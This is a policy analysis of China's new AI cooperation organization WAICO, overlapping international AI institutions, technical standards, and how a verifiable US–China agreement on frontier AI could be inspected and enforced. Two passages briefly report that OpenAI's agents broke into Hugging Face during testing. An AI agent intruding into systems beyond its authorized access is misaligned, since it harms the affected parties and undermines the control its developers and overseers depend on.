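The controls do much less to limit training courses or open models. China can copy a model for a hundred countries at almost no cost, and its engineers have written software, such as the open-source FlagOS, that helps the same model run on different makers' chips. WAICO will therefore probably deliver courses and models well before it delivers much computing power. A small model can run on a few ordinary machines, but the largest Chinese ones need racks of advanced chips. To run those at home, a member would have to wait for scarce Chinese hardware or buy American hardware on terms that Washington sets.

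## Whether a second institution weakens common rules

A new institution can weaken common rules by contradicting them, so that states have to choose which to follow. It can also weaken them by offering benefits that states could once get only by accepting stricter rules elsewhere. WAICO is not known to have done either. Scholars have studied both effects for more than twenty years, in fields such as trade, patents and climate, and their work makes it fairly clear when WAICO would start to weaken common rules.

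### Regime complexes

A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same issue, with none ranked above the others. Raustiala and Victor (2004) developed the idea in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* to explain a change in who owns seeds and plant genes. For most of history people treated these as a shared resource, but by the 1990s most governments treated them as property. The international rules came from at least five institutions: a treaty on plant breeders' rights, the UN's food agency, a network of crop research centres, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN biodiversity convention. Different states and officials negotiated in each, and there was no agreed way to settle conflicts between the institutions.

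Raustiala and Victor expected four things to happen in a regime complex. Existing rules would limit what negotiators could write next. States would go forum shopping, taking an issue to whichever institution was most likely to give the result they wanted. Rules from different institutions would contradict each other. Negotiators would be unable to make every text consistent, so they would write broad language and leave governments to work out its meaning in practice.

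Overlapping institutions delayed a common rule for plants but did not prevent one. The contradictions between them lasted for years, but a broad consensus on property rights emerged by the late 1990s. Rich and poor countries still disagreed about how to share the profits.

AI governance fits the description. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) called it a regime complex in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that a regime complex would develop instead of a single institution. In 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, and Guterres supported the idea, but governments have not created one.

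WAICO's official summaries use the kind of broad language Raustiala and Victor describe, since almost any government can promise AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The summaries' assurance about members' dealings with third parties resembles a "savings clause", which negotiators use to keep one agreement from interfering with another.

### Moving an issue or creating a rival

States sometimes use one international institution to challenge the rules, practices or mission of another. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) defines this by three conditions: an institution with established rules already exists, a dissatisfied coalition shifts its activity to a second institution, and the second institution's rules or practices conflict with those of the first or significantly change them.

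The coalition can move the issue to another existing body, which Morse and Keohane call regime shifting. In the 1980s American companies wanted stronger patent protection abroad. The World Intellectual Property Organization already handled the subject, but each country had one vote there and developing countries wanted weaker protection. Rich countries took the issue to the world trade talks, where they could make access to the new trading system depend on accepting their terms. The resulting agreement of 1994 set minimum standards that members of the World Trade Organization can enforce against each other. The move made the rules much stronger, though many developing countries had not wanted them.

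A coalition can also found a new body, which is called competitive regime creation. One of Morse and Keohane's examples is the International Renewable Energy Agency, which Germany and other governments founded in 2009 because they thought the older International Energy Agency neglected renewables. Like WAICO, the renewable energy agency is open to all UN members and gives advice and training instead of binding orders. The two energy agencies later agreed to work together.

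Western states have moved AI issues between forums too. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020). The project became the Global Partnership on AI, which the United States joined in 2020, partly to counter Chinese influence over AI rules.

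WAICO is an example of creating an institution, since China founded a new body instead of moving an issue to an existing one. Guey and colleagues also read it this way. Before founding WAICO, China, which has no vote at the OECD or the G7, supported talks on a new institution inside the UN. This roughly matches a sequence that Morse and Keohane describe, in which a coalition tries an existing forum, finds it unsatisfactory and then creates its own forum.

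WAICO is a weaker fit for the condition that rules or practices conflict. Its mission and admission practice differ from those of the Western-led bodies, but its official summaries contain no rule about AI that contradicts their rules. For now, it competes with them more for members and influence than over rules.

A rival institution can also improve cooperation in the long run. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that founding or moving to a rival body reduces the gains from cooperation at first, but because this also hurts the dissatisfied states, it shows that they are serious. The established institution may then compromise. One of the paper's case studies is development finance, where China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. In December 2015, the month the bank's charter took effect, the US Congress approved a long-delayed increase in China's votes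 at the International Monetary Fund, though the bank was only one of several pressures on Congress. Western governments have made no comparable concession to WAICO's members on AI rules.

### One body or many

Cihon and colleagues asked whether one institution should govern AI or several could do it well. They drew mainly on the history of trade and environmental treaties.

A single body can prevent rules from working against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to phase those down until 2016. A central body can also become so influential that others adjust to it. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules. Cihon and colleagues count this as evidence of the WTO's power, but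 it also shows that a strong central institution can hold back useful rules elsewhere.

Fragmentation also creates more forums, and poorer countries and civil society groups already struggle to follow the existing ones. Powerful states can send experts to all of them, which partly explains why the United States led most of the successful forum shopping in the cases that Cihon and colleagues cite. Competition between institutions could hurt WAICO's smaller members even though it gives them more forums to choose from.

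The main argument for having several bodies is speed. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. AI companies now release new models every few months, so rules that took eleven years to enter into force would cover technology no longer in use. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) also cite speed when they argue that governments should expand a network of institutions rather than consolidate them.

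Several bodies are also harder to block or capture than one. If a sole institution fails, it could discredit later and better proposals, whereas a regime complex fails completely only if all its parts fail. Separate bodies can also try different rules and copy the ones that work.

Cihon and colleagues also write that an institution can rarely have both strict rules and many members, a trade-off that underlies critics' doubts about WAICO's open membership. For example, negotiators limited the legal obligations in the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the US president could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

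They concluded that a well-designed central body would help, but that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because it would stand in the way of something better. They also warned that the real problem may be rivalry between states, which a new structure would not remove. That warning has held up, since the United States rejects global governance of AI altogether. WAICO therefore did not displace a central institution that governments were otherwise about to create.

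### What surveys of AI institutions show

The most systematic survey so far is by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg (2025), who coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions. According to Guey and colleagues, the survey found that the institutions have no hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe and differ little in what they do. WAICO adds to the overlap, but its focus on training and technology makes it less of a duplicate, and it brings a permanent body to a region that has few.

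Weak differentiation is the most worrying of these findings, because institutions compete mainly when they do the same job, and members can then leave for whichever asks least of them. Competition does not always lower standards. In election monitoring, a government that wants to prove its honesty may invite the strictest observers, because lenient ones convince nobody. Strict AI rules could likewise appeal to a country that wants to export AI to cautious buyers, but much less to one that only wants AI for its own ministries.

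Later research suggests that how conflicts start matters more than how many institutions exist. Kreuder-Sonnen, Schmotz and Zürn (2025), in *The complex effects of regime complexity*, argue that the effects of overlap between institutions depend on why actors turn it into open conflict and how they manage that conflict. The University of Jena reports that they analysed 77 such conflicts, some of which led to closer integration and others to fragmentation. They distinguish a separate type of conflict that arises as a side effect of a division of labour. Such conflicts should be easier to settle than those a state provokes deliberately, because nobody gains from prolonging them.

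Floridi (2026), a philosopher of technology, is more pessimistic. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, he argues that each new AI declaration without enforcement makes the next less credible, much as printing money reduces its value. He accepts that non-binding texts can prepare the way for laws, as European data protection principles did. To judge whether a text is likely to lead to law, he looks for a review date, a timetable for a binding agreement, specific duties for named actors, and monitoring or reporting. He finds that the summit declarations mostly fail this test, while the OECD principles arguably pass.

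The official summaries of WAICO mention none of these four features, though the agreement may contain some of them. Floridi's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that WAICO will produce enforceable rules. But most of the declarations he criticizes came from the AI summits and the UN, so his argument does not show that WAICO in particular causes weak rules.

### An illustrative choice between two bodies

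An example with invented numbers shows when a second institution does harm. A government can join a strict body, A, a looser one, B, or both. Joining A brings help worth 5 points, but its obligations subtract 3, mainly because A requires independent tests of AI used in public services. Joining B brings help worth 4 points, and its obligations subtract 1. The government chooses the option with the highest total.

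| Situation | Joins A only | Joins B only | Joins both | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible rules, different help | 5 − 3 = 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 9 − 4 = 5 | Both |
| Conflicting rules | 5 − 3 = 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Impossible | B |
| Compatible rules, similar help | 5 − 3 = 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 6 − 4 = 2 | B |

If A and B have compatible rules but offer different help, the government joins both and still carries out A's tests, so B does not weaken the common rules.

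Now suppose B requires its members to accept each other's AI products without further tests. The government cannot obey both bodies, so it chooses B, although it would have joined A if B had not existed. In general, it picks the looser body when

cost of A − cost of B > help from A − help from B

Here the government saves 2 points of cost and gives up only 1 point of help. A could win the government back by adding more than 1 point of help or by negotiating an exception that removed the conflict.

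The strict body, A, can lose members even without a conflict. If both bodies offer much the same training, A's help might add only 2 points for a government that already has B's. A's obligations take away 3 points, so the government leaves A. This is why the weak differentiation found in Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg's survey matters.

A can also create the conflict itself by forbidding its members to join B. With the numbers above, the government would then leave A. The draft American letter on Pax Silica would impose such a ban on Kazakhstan. Pax Silica has few published rules, so if Kazakhstan left, Washington would mostly lose a partner rather than a state bound by strict standards.

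Most of WAICO's members do not face these choices, because they belong to none of the main Western-led bodies and gave up no stricter obligations by signing. Common rules could still weaken later if training and technology from Shanghai made these members less willing to accept strict rules in return for help from elsewhere.

Cihon and colleagues suggest asking whether institutions contradict each other, whether they take steps to work together, and whether they fill gaps. WAICO has no known contradiction with other bodies so far, and its cooperation with them consists mainly of China's promises to support the UN. It could ease the shortage of computing power in poor countries, but nothing suggests that it will limit the most dangerous AI systems, a gap that Cihon and colleagues identified in 2020.

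### The contest over the internet

Governments have argued for more than twenty years about who should run the internet. Its technical rules come mainly from "multistakeholder" bodies, in which engineers, companies and civil society groups take part alongside or instead of governments. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes the protocols that let computers communicate. ICANN, a non-profit in California, coordinates domain names and numerical addresses, and did so under a US government contract until 2016. China, Russia and many developing countries wanted governments to have more control, preferably through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where each state has one vote.

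A 2005 UN summit in Tunis ended in a compromise in which ICANN kept its role and the UN created the Internet Governance Forum. The forum discusses policy but, as Cihon and colleagues note, it cannot negotiate agreements or even consolidate principles.

The dispute intensified at an ITU conference in Dubai in December 2012. Russia, China and several Arab states proposed giving governments equal rights to manage the internet's names and addresses. They withdrew the proposal, but the revised telecommunications treaty still included articles on network security and unwanted bulk messages, which critics feared would justify censorship. Of the 144 countries entitled to sign, 89 did. The United States, Britain, Japan and the EU's members refused, as did India and Kenya. States that did not join remained bound by the 1988 version, so the conference left countries under two versions of the treaty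 instead of one.

The internet's technical rules did not split. Computers in Shanghai and San Francisco still use the same basic protocols and domain name system, although China blocks many foreign sites. In 2019 Huawei and Chinese partners proposed a new set of protocols at the ITU. Western governments and internet engineers objected, and the ITU did not adopt them.

The pressure also contributed to the US government's decision, announced in 2014, to give up its contract with ICANN, which it did in October 2016. Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance probably mattered more than the ITU dispute, and the government had promised such a change since the 1990s. It also refused in advance to hand its role to an intergovernmental body, so the multistakeholder system became less American but did not become the system China and Russia had wanted.

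The case fits regime shifting better than regime creation, because the ITU already existed. It supports the view that a rival forum can divide governments for years without destroying common technical rules. A country that adopts incompatible internet protocols cuts itself off from most of the network, so even governments that dislike the system have a strong reason to keep it. AI safety rules lack that protection, because a company that skips a safety test still has a working model that it can sell abroad. Common safety rules will therefore break more easily than common protocols unless buyers or governments refuse untested systems.

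### Technical standards for AI

AI standards have also remained partly common so far. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up a joint committee on AI in 2017. The committee held its first full meeting in Beijing in 2018, and the American standards institute runs its secretariat. Chinese, American and European experts still work on the same drafts, and national standards bodies vote on them. A standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so neither China nor the United States can pass or block one alone.

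In December 2023 the two organizations published the committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organization should manage its use and development of AI. Companies can pay auditors to certify that they follow it, and China has adopted it as a national standard. The standard covers processes such as assigning responsibility and assessing risk but sets no limit on what a model may do, which makes it much easier for rivals to accept.

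Even these common standards have competitors. The EU asked its own standards bodies to write separate standards for the EU AI Act, because the international standard focuses on managing risks within an organization, while the Act aims to protect people's health, safety and rights. By 2019, Chinese companies including ZTE and Dahua had proposed facial recognition standards at the ITU, whose texts many developing countries adopt. WAICO therefore did not start the divergence in standards, which is not only between China and the West.

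WAICO could strengthen common standards. Many of its members rarely send experts to the ISO/IEC committee, and WAICO could train those experts, pay for their travel and help governments apply the finished standards. China's 2025 plan favoured existing standards bodies, which is a good sign, but the harmonizing role the RCC attributes to WAICO could mean either adopting international standards or writing new ones.

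A WAICO standard on a subject that ISO and IEC already cover would weaken common rules more than another declaration of principles would. WTO rules require members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where suitable ones exist. An organization open to every state could claim that its standards qualify, and a government could then cite a weaker WAICO standard to defend weaker rules at home. Public procurement would make the split harder to reverse, because a ministry that had bought systems certified under one standard would have to pay to retest or replace them if it switched to the other.

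## What one verifiable regime would need from both sides

AI safety rules lack the practical pressure that keeps internet protocols the same across countries, so the United States and China would probably accept a limit on dangerous AI only if each could verify, by methods both trusted, that the other was keeping it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of possible methods, says verification is needed because a state that restrained itself alone could put itself at a strategic disadvantage.

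Inspectors could already make some of the necessary checks on frontier AI, but other checks need several years of work. Getting permission is harder, because no international body has the right to inspect AI companies in either country.

### What an agreement would have to contain

Inspectors cannot check whether AI is "safe and fair", so an agreement needs a rule they can measure. Many proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which the rule applies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of checks on AI hardware, explains that negotiators can set the threshold as a total, counted in single calculations called floating-point operations, or as a processing speed. A total depends on things that inspectors can count or estimate:

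training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of speed used × time

If the parties set the threshold at 10^26 operations, as a 2023 American executive order did before Trump repealed it, a training run at that threshold would need about 29,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, running for 100 days. Each H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so if training uses 40% of that speed, one chip does about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in that time. Together the chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes.

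Compute is only a rough guide to danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses training compute thresholds as a stand-in because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss a better rule, such as international approval of a developer's safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe). Developers also keep getting more capable models from the same amount of compute, so the parties would have to revise the thresholds often. And a rule covering only training would not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing this summer. A useful agreement would also need to cover how companies test and use their models internally, which is harder to measure.

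The parties would also need a list of the chips and data centres that the rule covers. *How to Catch a GPU* includes AI accelerators, the specialized chips in AI data centres, but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. Each government would declare its accelerators and large sites, and the others would check the declaration against sales and customs records. These records are fairly good because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

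A full declaration by China would list many chips that reached the country in breach of American law. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the independent research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Beijing would be very unlikely to make such a declaration unless Washington promised not to use it for prosecutions and sanctions.

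Inspectors need access to the sites on the list, with agreed rules on notice and on what they may examine. Private companies own most of the important data centres, so both governments would need legal power to let foreign inspectors in. The United States and China already let international inspectors into private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they have belonged to since 1997.

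Those companies would want to protect their secrets, especially model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* recommends "structured transparency", in which the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, and companies withhold the weights, training data and customer data. An inspector might learn that a site stayed below the threshold without learning what its owner was building.

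Finally, the agreement needs a response to breaches. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that its methods detect violations but cannot enforce compliance on their own. How severe the response must be depends on how good the detection is. Suppose a government gains G from a breach that nobody finds and loses L from one that inspectors find, and they find a breach with probability p. Cheating is a bad bet when

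p × L > (1 − p) × G

If inspectors find 90% of breaches, a loss one-ninth as large as the gain from a breach is enough to deter it. If they find 45%, the loss must be more than 1.2 times the gain.

The UN Security Council could not impose such a loss on the United States or China, since each has a veto. The other country would have to respond. It might first demand an explanation, then request an extra inspection, and finally suspend its own obligations. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust between the two.

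### Which checks work now

In November a dozen researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026). The paper examines how to turn broad goals into checkable claims and concludes that the available methods vary in maturity.

| What needs checking | Main methods | Who could check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a large data centre exists | Satellite images, power and construction records | Governments, independent researchers | Usable now |
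| Whether declared chips are on site | Visits, live video tours, sales records | International inspectors, export officials | Usable now |
| Whether a site is running a very large training job | Records of workloads and network traffic, monitoring devices | Inspectors with equipment both sides trust | Needs development and installation |
| Whether test results come from the model in question | Witnessed tests, later cryptographic proofs | Safety institutes or a joint team | Partly ready |
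| Whether employees know of a breach | Protected reporting channels | A body independent of the employer | Depends on national law |
| Whether a site is actively deceiving inspectors | Surprise visits, hardware tests and continuous monitoring combined | A large permanent inspectorate | Not yet feasible |

Physical inspection is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits. The highest level adds hardware tests and monitoring designed to detect active deception, but the researchers who proposed the scale said that level was not yet feasible.

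Some checks do not require an inspector to travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* classes video inspections of data centres as relatively established, including live tours in which an auditor directs the camera. It treats short-notice requests for a buyer to return particular chips as novel. Export officials could use these methods now, and governments could learn from the results before relying on them in a treaty.

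Verifying what the chips are doing is much harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a data centre's computing clusters and the outside world. The method does not need a processor that both sides trust, which is useful because each government would suspect equipment made by the other. But it supplies only raw evidence of how the chips were used, and inspectors would still need other tools to decide whether that use broke the rule.

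*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is fairly optimistic despite pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It finds that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware and that others would need major investment. Checks on AI development and use in data centres appear possible within a few years, but only with serious effort. These judgements are about engineering, and *How to Catch a GPU* explicitly leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which could delay inspectors much longer than missing equipment would.

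A verifiable regime cannot rely on companies' own reports alone. The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China have all introduced some form of self-reporting, but says that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. The voluntary accord that American AI companies signed in September includes external reviews, but it gives China no way to confirm the results.

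### Where the compute is

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute was higher, at 78%. China has a larger share of the number of chips, about 18%, but it relies more on weaker ones.

China's share is even smaller when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned more than 70%. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it probably understates what they can use.

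The two countries matter even more in training leading models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that they account for nearly all the estimated training compute of the frontier models in Epoch's database. A treaty signed by every government except these two would therefore cover very little of the activity it was meant to control.

A simple case shows how much access matters. Suppose inspectors find 90% of breaches at sites they can enter, but can enter only sites that hold half the relevant compute. If breaches are spread evenly across the compute, inspectors find

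0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

or 45% of them. The same calculation with Epoch's figures for location gives the following results.

| Where inspectors have access | Share of compute | Share of all breaches found |
|---|---|---|
| China only | 10% | 9% |
| Sites holding half of all compute | 50% | 45% |
| United States only | 72% | 65% |
| United States and China | 82% | 74% |
| United States, China and half of the rest | 91% | 82% |

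Wider access helps much more than better instruments. If inspectors can enter half the sites, improving their success rate from 90% to 99% raises the share of all breaches they find from 45% to 49.5%. If they kept the 90% rate and gained access to sites with 80% of the compute, they would find 72%. This assumes that breaches are spread evenly, which is generous, since a government that planned a breach would have little reason to let inspectors into the site. If only a fifth of breaches occurred at open sites, inspectors with access to half the sites and a 90% success rate would find 18%.

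The world total can also be misleading. With access to the United States alone, inspectors would find 65% of all breaches but none in China, and no American government would accept that. China's 10% share is small, but it has been enough for Chinese companies to build models close behind the American ones.

The gap in compute would also make it harder to choose a rule. A limit on the size of each training run would restrict American companies first, because they have the most chips. A freeze on each country's total compute would preserve a sevenfold American lead. China would probably prefer the limit, and the United States the freeze.

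### Whether WAICO or a Western-led body could do the checking

WAICO's declared aims are broad enough to include frontier safety, but its announced functions do not include testing advanced models or inspecting data centres. Members could extend the mandate, but WAICO's inspectors would still have no right to enter American sites. They would mainly inspect companies in China, WAICO's host, because it is the only member with companies close to the frontier.

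None of the Western-led bodies could inspect a Chinese data centre without Beijing's consent, and none has the power to inspect its own members' AI companies. The network of safety institutes has the most relevant technical skill, but China is not a member.

Outsiders can test a Chinese model without permission once its developer has released the weights. The American government's AI standards centre did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Such tests reveal nothing certain about a company's unreleased models, which an agreement on frontier AI would most need to cover.

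China would also have to decide which body represents it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists many Chinese ministries, security agencies and technical networks with an interest in AI, but finds that no body in Beijing is clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. American inspectors would need a Chinese counterpart that could define dangerous capabilities with them and had enough authority to make an agreement last.

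### How the atomic energy agency grew

Advocates of global AI inspections often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. President Eisenhower proposed it at the UN in December 1953. The Soviet Union was wary at first but joined the negotiations, and 81 states unanimously approved the agency's statute in October 1956. To ensure that the agency could not start without major powers, the negotiators required 18 ratifications, including at least three from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. When the statute took effect in July 1957, both Cold War rivals were members.

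The agency's first rules for inspections, known as safeguards, came in 1961 and applied only to small reactors. The Soviet Union opposed strong safeguards until about 1963. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required member states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The 1991 Gulf War revealed that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme. After this discovery, governments agreed in 1997, forty years after the agency was founded, on a new protocol that gave inspectors more information and wider access.

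This history supports starting with a weak agency that includes both rivals, because members can strengthen it later. WAICO and the Western-led bodies can also grow, but neither side's institutions include the rival whose consent matters most.

The IAEA is a poorer precedent for inspecting the rivals themselves. It never verified the American or Soviet arsenals, and the five recognized nuclear powers accept its inspections only at sites they offer voluntarily. The two superpowers checked each other's weapons under separate agreements. The first, in 1972, relied mainly on satellites, and a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles added on-site inspections. Frontier AI is more like those arsenals than like a small country's reactor, because the activity that most needs checking takes place in the two most powerful states.

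Nuclear inspectors also have an easier measurement to make. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a state to make a bomb, and sets its inspection schedules partly by how quickly a state could make one. Governments have no agreed equivalent for AI. They would have to decide how much compute matters and how soon inspectors must notice its misuse, then revise both as the technology changed.

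### Four routes

| Route | Who would check the two leading countries | What must come first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One UN agency | International inspectors | Consent from both countries, and a budget | Slow, and Washington rejects it |
| A US–China agreement that others join | Each other, or a joint team | A narrow rule that both want | Other states have little say at the start |
| Two inspectorates that recognize each other's findings | Each side's own inspectors | Common methods and some shared visits | Each must believe the other's inspectors |
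| Separate regimes with no mutual checks | Only their own authorities | Nothing new | Neither can confirm the other's restraint |

A single UN agency would be the fairest option for other states, because they would help write the rules from the start. Its inspectors would also be harder to accuse of working for a rival. The IAEA shows that rivals can found such an agency together, and chemical weapons inspections show that both governments can accept visits to private industry. But Trump told the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This option is unavailable while that remains American policy.

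The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the IAEA most of its work, is a strong precedent for a US–China agreement that others join. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967. Other governments then won changes, and those that gave up nuclear weapons were promised access to civilian nuclear technology. A US–China agreement on AI would cover about 82% of compute from its first day. Countries with the rest could later accept inspections in return for chips, models and training. However, the two leaders might write rules that protect their own position, as many non-nuclear states think the nuclear powers did.

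Two inspectorates would let each side keep its own institutions. Europe offers a limited precedent, since the IAEA draws on the work of Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, but keeps the right to check for itself. Brazil and Argentina, former nuclear rivals, went further in 1991 by creating a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites. Both cases suggest that recognition works when each side can see the evidence. An American promise to accept a Chinese certificate without a right to visit would provide very little assurance.

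The regimes are now separate. Domestic rules can still prevent accidents, and governments can copy one another's good ideas without a treaty. But the nuclear history gives little support for keeping the regimes separate. Each government would have to rely mainly on its own intelligence services to judge the other's AI, and might assume the worst when the evidence was unclear.

The second route looks the most promising, and its early stages could be much less formal than a treaty. Asia Society expects the US–China talks to produce a layered arrangement over at least one to two years, possibly including expert evaluation channels and political oversight. The two governments could add a joint inspectorate later, or an international agency could take over once the method had proved effective.

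### The US–China talks in 2026

The United States and China discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed after Trump took office. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round on AI safety. Former American officials supported the plan because talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

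On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. China's account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges candid and constructive.

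Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced more. The two countries set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and agreed to open a channel for incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The White House did not define an incident. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance".

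Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This commitment is broader than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but Bessent described no way of checking it, and neither military would readily let the other examine its command systems.

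An incident channel is a sensible start because it needs little trust and no inspectors. But it depends entirely on self-reporting, so a government would learn of a dangerous failure in the other country only if that country chose to disclose it or the government's own intelligence services discovered it.

Chips remain the largest unsettled dispute. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published on 2 December, describes Washington's choice as one between making deals with China and strictly enforcing its controls, and predicts a policy somewhere between the two. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

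### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China dismissed the claims the next day, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Reuters has reported that Chinese officials defended distillation during talks in July, calling it a standard technique.

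That month, Pakistan Today's *US-China AI dispute threatens safety dialogue* (2026) warned that the dispute over Chinese models and possible American sanctions could derail the September talks. It did not, and the governments met less than two weeks after the agencies' accusation and agreed on the dialogue within the same month. The dispute has done less damage to diplomacy than many feared, perhaps because both governments wanted the summits to succeed.

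Distrust on both sides could hinder verification. An American company that believes Chinese rivals are copying its models will resist any visit that might reveal how it trains them. Chinese companies may suspect that American inspectors are collecting evidence for sanctions. Both problems strengthen the case for narrow checks and a firm rule that inspectors' findings be used only for the safety agreement.

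Distillation also makes training compute a less reliable measure of what a model can do, because a model that learns from a stronger one may need less compute to reach the same ability. The parties would therefore have to test models' abilities as well as count the chips that trained them.

### Does rivalry rule out a single regime?

American officials who reject global rules think a technological lead protects the United States better than a treaty would. Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy make a related argument about democracies in general, which they think have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also accepts that cooperation may be unnecessary if strong chip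 controls and very strong security around model weights preserve the American lead.

Good evidence supports part of this view. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the American share of new compute has been rising. A government with such an advantage has less reason to accept limits. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports another obstacle, which is that each country sees the other as the problem.

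But a lead over China does not protect Americans from their own companies' failures. Khalid makes this point in the opinion article *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), noting that the Hugging Face break-in involved no Chinese model or laboratory. Racing to stay ahead could make such failures more likely by leaving less time for testing. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), the legal scholars Martin and Kelly go further, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

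The disagreement depends largely on what each side fears most. If the main danger is a rival with better AI, a country that holds back risks falling behind and is tempted to cheat. But both countries have a reason to allow checks if the main danger is a system neither can control, because each would be harmed by the other's recklessness. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections in Cold War treaties while still aiming missiles at each other, which suggests that rivalry alone does not prevent such agreements. The treaties do not show that governments can agree quickly enough for AI.

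### How WAICO might help

Xi presented WAICO in July as a way to unite the international community on AI development and governance, according to Xinhua, but he did not describe how a development organization could lead to a system of inspections.

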